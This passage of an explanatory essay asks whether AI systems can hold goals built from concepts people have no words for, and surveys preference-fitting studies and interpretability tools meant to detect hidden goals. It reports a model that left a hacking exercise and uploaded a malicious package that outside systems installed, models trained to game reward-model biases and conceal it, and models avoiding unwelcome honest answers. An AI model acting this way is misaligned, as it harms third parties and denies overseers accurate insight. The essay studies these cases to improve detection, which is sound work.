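Another approach infers preferences from many choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes were short sentences about things like receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers assigned each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the chance of choosing x over y as

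P(x over y) = Φ[ (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ],

where Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The method also uncovered preferences nobody had intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

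A good fit shows that a model's choices are consistent, but not what they are based on. The formula gives each sentence its own number, so it would fit just as well if the model ranked the outcomes by an internal feature that no one could describe. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, but this shows only that the information is present, not that the choices depend on it. And since people wrote all 500 sentences, the study could not have detected a preference for something that none of the sentences mentioned.

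The fitted utilities may not act as goals outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition in which the winning entry would bring about some outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve. The models may not have believed the offer, or post-training may have taught them to work equally hard for any acceptable cause.

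Choices with consequences seem more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from decisions with uncertain results, and these described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using even tests of this type to diagnose a particular system and not as proof of a stable utility function, because their results change with the prompt, the model and the subject.

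In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear, and preferred technical work to real estate. The researchers call many of these preferences emergent because training does not obviously explain them. The findings fit Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of unexpected drives, though people already have words for all of these drives.

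One result is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues let the models write about anything they liked, then used language models to devise questions that would produce similar answers. Nearly all the models preferred these questions to every category of real question, often by a wide margin. The researchers call this a preference for "leisure", but the label is partly a placeholder, since the category is defined by its resemblance to what models write when they choose the topic. Writing quality may explain the preference, because the models also preferred well-written questions, and questions made by a language model may have been better written than those from a public website. If good writing and familiar topics did not explain it, "leisure" would be a promising place to look for a machine-only concept that influences choices.

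### When stated beliefs and actions disagree

Many current models write out their thoughts before acting. In a September 2026 assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic warned against relying on this reasoning to identify a model's goal. Its Claude models were taking part in hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulated, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access to the real internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first concluded that it believed this. The company now regrets making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

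Follow-up experiments showed why. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it went outside the exercise about 45% of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live public machine stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

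The difference matters for identifying goals because, as with KataGo's lost games, an action is evidence for a goal only in combination with a belief. Claude Mythos 5's actions fit the goal of solving a harmless exercise if it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, and the goal of solving the exercise even if that harmed strangers if it did not. Both goals are easy to state, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. However, most of its methods produce words, so they could easily have missed a goal with no good description. Investigators read the model's reasoning, asked it questions, and used tools that translate its internal activity into text or compare it with the activity that precedes particular words. They also replayed edited transcripts, a method that depends less on words, and found that the model's persistence with its task explained much of what it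 did.

### Does longer training weaken human concepts?

Human concepts have their greatest advantage at the start of post-training, when almost everything a language model knows has come from text. Longer reinforcement learning could reduce that advantage by rewarding other features millions of times. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will create more opportunities for goals that do not belong to any character. They think this is most plausible for systems that work with unfamiliar data, such as genomes or industrial sensor readings, or that run hundreds of factories directly. A network trained by reinforcement learning from random weights has no human characters to draw on. AlphaZero was trained this way and still had a familiar goal, but its designers had built that goal in.

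Evidence about how much post-training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. They also cite another 2025 study in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Both studies are about abilities, and a system can gain a new skill without gaining a new goal. Developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that the persona selection model predicted behaviour as well as before.

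In Anthropic's assessment, investigators found that biased reasoning of the kind seen in the incidents also occurred during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more common as training went on. It has generally declined in newer models, and adding training tasks designed to encourage good behaviour reduced it further. This is evidence against the idea that longer training must make behaviour worse, but it is weak evidence about strange goals, since the investigators were measuring a fault they had already named.

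*AI Revealed Preferences* offers weak evidence in the other direction. Different models agreed closely about which questions to answer (a typical rank correlation of 0.79) but less closely about which professional tasks to work on (around 0.5 to 0.6). Developers may train their systems for professional work in different ways, which would make the models' preferences differ. But the two sets of tasks also differ in many other ways, and models can disagree with one another while all having goals that people understand.

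Training agents on one another's messages could remove another influence that favours human concepts. A model that writes for people has to use concepts they understand, but agents rewarded only for joint success need to be understood only by each other. Pierucci and colleagues suggest, but do not demonstrate, that representations without a human counterpart could spread and stabilise among interacting agents, even while their messages looked readable. Even if this happened, the agents might use the new concepts only to coordinate work on an ordinary goal.

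However, new models learn from text about earlier AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues suggest that this gradually builds a shared idea of what an assistant is. Later models could use that idea as a starting point even after much more reinforcement learning.

### Observations that would favour each side

The test suggested earlier separates a feature from its nearest human counterpart. If it showed a system's choices following a feature that people had seriously tried and failed to describe, the case for strange goals would be much stronger. It would also help if researchers accounted for every named property they could think of and still found consistent preferences, especially if those preferences grew during reinforcement learning.

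Researchers could describe a system's goals in ordinary language and use the description to predict its choices in situations far from training. Repeated success would be evidence that the goals are built from human concepts, particularly if altering human-like character traits inside the network changed its choices as expected. Success in everyday conversations would be weaker evidence, since a strange goal and a familiar one could easily lead to the same choices there.

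Carlsmith's argument suggests a more direct experiment. Researchers could take two networks of the same design, train one on human text first, and start the other from random weights. Both would then receive the same rewards in the same simple world, where a human concept and some unnamed feature always agreed. If Carlsmith is right, the text-trained network should follow the human concept more often in later tests where the two differed. Repeating these tests as training continued would show whether this difference between the networks fades. Another version could train pairs of agents to cooperate, requiring only some pairs to write messages that people could understand.

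## Can people identify a goal they have no word for?

Investigators can test whether a system's choices follow an unnamed feature without saying what the feature means. They need only designation, a reliable way to locate, measure and change the feature. Pierucci and colleagues propose interpreting the feature last.

Researchers can learn a good deal about a feature by designating it. They can find out which inputs activate it, which other features it resembles, and what happens when they combine it with a similar feature. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to research on sperm whales. Biologists can describe the rhythm and tempo of the whales' calls in detail, though they don't know what many of the calls communicate.

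If investigators had identified the feature behind a goal, they could predict the system's choices by measuring it. They would not yet know whether they should want the system to succeed. They could observe how the world changes as the feature increases, but they would need some interpretation to judge situations they had never seen.

### A word for something nobody has described

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining *neologisms*, or new words, for machine concepts. A new word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it, and combine it with words they already have. It also discourages hasty interpretation. In 2017, OpenAI found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call this concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder not to equate it with the human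 concept.

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. They trained only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. Each training example consisted of a question, a request for the kind of answer the new word described, and an answer that showed some behaviour, such as flattering the user.

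They trained words for seven behaviours: long answers, short answers, single sentences, flattery, refusals, wrong answers and overuse of the word "like". They scored each word by how far it moved the model from its usual answers towards the training examples:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The trained word closed 98% of that gap, compared with an average of 92% across all seven behaviours.

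The researchers then asked Gemma 12 questions about what each word meant, had a stronger model condense the replies into a description, and used the description in place of the new word. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, although the training examples had never described the behaviours. The first single-word synonym that Gemma gave closed only 25%.

This check shows whether a description produces the behaviour, but not whether the description is accurate. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the trained word did. But it told the model, among other things, to reply with a random word or string of characters, which would make almost any answer wrong. A model can also fail to describe something simple. For overuse of "like", the trained word closed 103% of the gap and the description only 32%, though a person could describe the behaviour in a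 few words. A model's failure to explain a word is therefore weak evidence that the concept is untranslatable.

Some synonyms worked for no reason that people could see, and Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked in Gemini, Google's larger model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The concept is ordinary brevity, even though "lack" is a strange word for it.

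Other odd synonyms may come from the training method. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Gemma may have been giving synonyms for "accurate", though asking for an "identical" answer still closed 57% of the gap.

All seven behaviours began as human descriptions. The researchers came closer to a machine's concept when they trained a word for answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. This concept is defined by Gemini's own probabilities, much as the goal "collect whatever activates feature 4,017" is defined by a network's activations. The word may still have partly captured the familiar idea of a short answer, since 63%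 of the answers were also short.

### Translating activity into sentences

A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a network's internal activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activity of one layer at one token and writes a text. The *reconstructor* receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activity ĥ is close to the original h. The quality of reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

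FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activity and E is the average over many cases. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for Claude models scored about 0.3–0.4 after learning from summaries that another Claude model had written, and reached 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

This score measures the share of the variation in the activity that the reconstructor can recover from the text, whether or not that variation affects the network's choices. Suppose a network's activity consists of two independent values with variances of 9 and 1, and its choices depend only on the second. A text that gives the first value exactly and omits the second scores 0.9 but contains no information about the goal.

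A short text also has to leave something out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' texts are under 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a text can carry at most about 8,300 bits, whereas a layer with 4,096 values of 16 bits each can hold 65,536. Real activity is much more regular than arbitrary values would be, so more of it might fit, but perhaps only in a code that people could not read. Some early versions of the verbalizer drifted into garbled text even as their scores rose. The researchers prevented this by starting from readable summaries and penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. This keeps the text in English, but it probably also favours familiar content over anything hard to say in English.

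The finished texts seem to carry their information in their meaning. Paraphrasing or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. Editing them could also change what a model did. While Claude Opus 4.6 was planning a rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words. They rebuilt the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

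Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to pick out an internal state and still describe it wrongly. They discuss an experiment in which a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the model's instructions showed a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text describing the model's internal activity, then adjusting the activity to match, made odd numbers much more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the text had captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a leaning towards one kind of answer, because either would respond to the edit in the same way.

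The texts also contain many false claims. For instance, one text about Korean historical records named a source that was not in the original passage. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that the reward also misses real differences between texts. For example, one text might fit activity that is +1 or −1 equally often, while another fits activity that is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise +2 or −2 equally often. The best single guess in both cases is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so the two texts earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues trained a verbalizer on the whole range of activity compatible with each text, which slowed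 the growth of false claims.

Despite these faults, the texts can reveal things that a model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activity than with the original document. With longer training, performance on the question about a book's period rose and then fell, even as reconstruction continued to improve.

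Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a model with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained it to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. AI investigators with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the goal without access to the training data. With sparse autoencoders, they found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the goal behind them.

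A goal acquired late in training might be easier to find by comparing the model with an earlier version. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) translated into words the difference in activity between a model trained to conceal a secret word and the original model. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. But the hidden content in all these tests was something people could already put into words, so the tests don't show how well the method would work for a concept that English expresses badly.

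### Which words is a model ready to say?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper tool called the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates which words a pattern of activity makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers measured how small changes in a layer's activity at one token t affect the final layer at that token and every later token t′, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

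J = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) ], for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a layer's activity by J estimates how that activity typically affects the final layer. The model's usual output step then turns that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

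The part of the activity that the lens reads held only 6–7% of the variance in a typical representation of a concept. Yet swapping this part put the new concept's word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in only 5%. So even with an FVE of 0.8, the text could be missing a small part of the activity that determines what the model says.

The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer phrases, which helps with concepts that have long names but not with those that have no name. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a plan may not show up clearly if its key concept has no single-token name, and that a well-practised behaviour may bypass the part of the model's activity that the lens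 reads.

Some lists of top words made no sense to the people who read them, and they don't know whether these lists are noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise. If such a list came from a feature that reliably drove a system's choices, that feature would be a good place to look for a machine-only concept.

### Letting the model teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should help people understand them through conversation. In *agentic interpretability*, a model keeps track of what a person knows and has misunderstood, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. In a hypothetical example, a talking version of AlphaZero introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve. The player can ask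 questions, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not do. This approach may suit concepts that people learn through use, as Kuhn's physics students learned "force".

The method needs the model to cooperate. Kim and colleagues accept that it could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and think methods that examine the network directly are better suited to high-stakes cases. They also suggest combining the two in "open-model surgery", in which researchers change the model's internal activity while asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see. But even an honest model may be unable to describe what drives its choices, just as Gemma could not describe its overuse of "like".

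Such a conversation is hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two lessons are the same. Kim and colleagues stress practical results, such as whether developers find faults faster. When the lesson is about a goal, the most useful test is whether the person can then predict, without help, the system's choices in new situations. The predictions should be scored against the system's actual choices, because a learner graded by the teacher may learn only what the teacher approves of.

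### A worked example: coining "velk"

Suppose a robot at a recycling plant repeatedly takes one of two objects from a conveyor belt. Its training rewarded it based on each object's sale price. The operators list 12 properties it might prefer, including price, weight, size and metal content. Price alone predicts 71% of its choices, and the best combination of all 12 predicts 78%. The operators then assemble pairs of objects that match on all 12 properties. When the robot sees one of these pairs again with the positions swapped, it chooses the same object 97% of the time, so it has a steady preference that the 12 properties don't explain.

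The operators search the network for a feature that is higher for the object the robot takes than for the one it leaves. They use half of their records for the search and find a feature that predicts 95% of the choices in the other half. A feature near the network's output might only record a decision already made, so they check that the value of the one they found for each object doesn't depend on the other object. They then raise the feature for the object the robot was about to leave. The robot switches in 82 of 100 pairs, compared with 6 of 100 when they make equally large changes in random directions.

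They have now picked out the feature, which they name "velk". A natural-language autoencoder describes its activity as "folded, reflective food packaging". People who use only this description correctly predict just 74% of the robot's choices, so the description is not an adequate interpretation.

The operators therefore teach the word by example. Trainees look at 200 pairs, guess which object in each has more velk, and learn the answer after each guess. A second group studies the same pairs with the answers shuffled, to show how much practice alone helps. On 100 new matched pairs, the first group predicts 88% of the robot's choices and the second predicts 52%. Although nobody in the first group can define velk, they can make claims such as "crushing a can lowers its velk", which others can check against the network.

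Velk might still be only a sign of something else the robot is pursuing. To test this, the operators look for cases where velk and the properties that usually accompany it don't occur together, and they give the robot several ways to obtain velk. The robot clears obstacles to reach objects with more velk, passes up easier-to-reach objects with less, and flattens boxes only when this increases their velk. These results support the hypothesis that its goal is to collect as much velk as possible.

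Later, the plant begins to accept electronic waste. The trainees' accuracy falls to 61%, but the feature still predicts 94% of the robot's choices. The trainees have learned a concept with slightly different boundaries from the robot's, which more examples might correct. In winter, frost covers many objects, and on these the feature predicts only 55% of choices. Raising the feature no longer changes what the robot does. More lessons in velk would not help, because the robot is now choosing by something else, and the operators have to search again to find it.

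### Will the predictions hold in new situations?

Someone who predicts familiar cases correctly may still fail on new ones. Someone who predicts 300 randomly chosen decisions without a mistake can be about 95% confident that their error rate is below 1%, but only for decisions drawn from the same source. If one object in a thousand has frost on it, a random sample of 300 will contain no frosty objects about 74% of the time. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar problem with labels for network features. A label may predict a feature's activity well because it names something that usually accompanies what the feature responds to, and then fail when the data change.

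Reading a network's activity does not automatically solve this problem. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether tools for reading this activity help predict if an edit to the prompt will change a model's behaviour. Several of the tools, including natural-language autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a network's activity in one situation may contain little information about what the model would do in another.

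Investigators can partly compensate by looking for difficult cases, as the program trained to beat KataGo did. The operators could train a program to find objects for which the trainees, or the velk reading itself, wrongly predict what the robot will do. If the program found none, that would be stronger evidence than passing a random test. It would not be proof, because new adversaries beat even the retrained versions of KataGo.

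The operators can also keep testing while the robot works, by comparing the velk reading with the robot's choice at every step and stopping the robot when the two begin to disagree. This will catch many changes that no earlier test covered, but it is not enough where the first wrong prediction could lead to serious harm.
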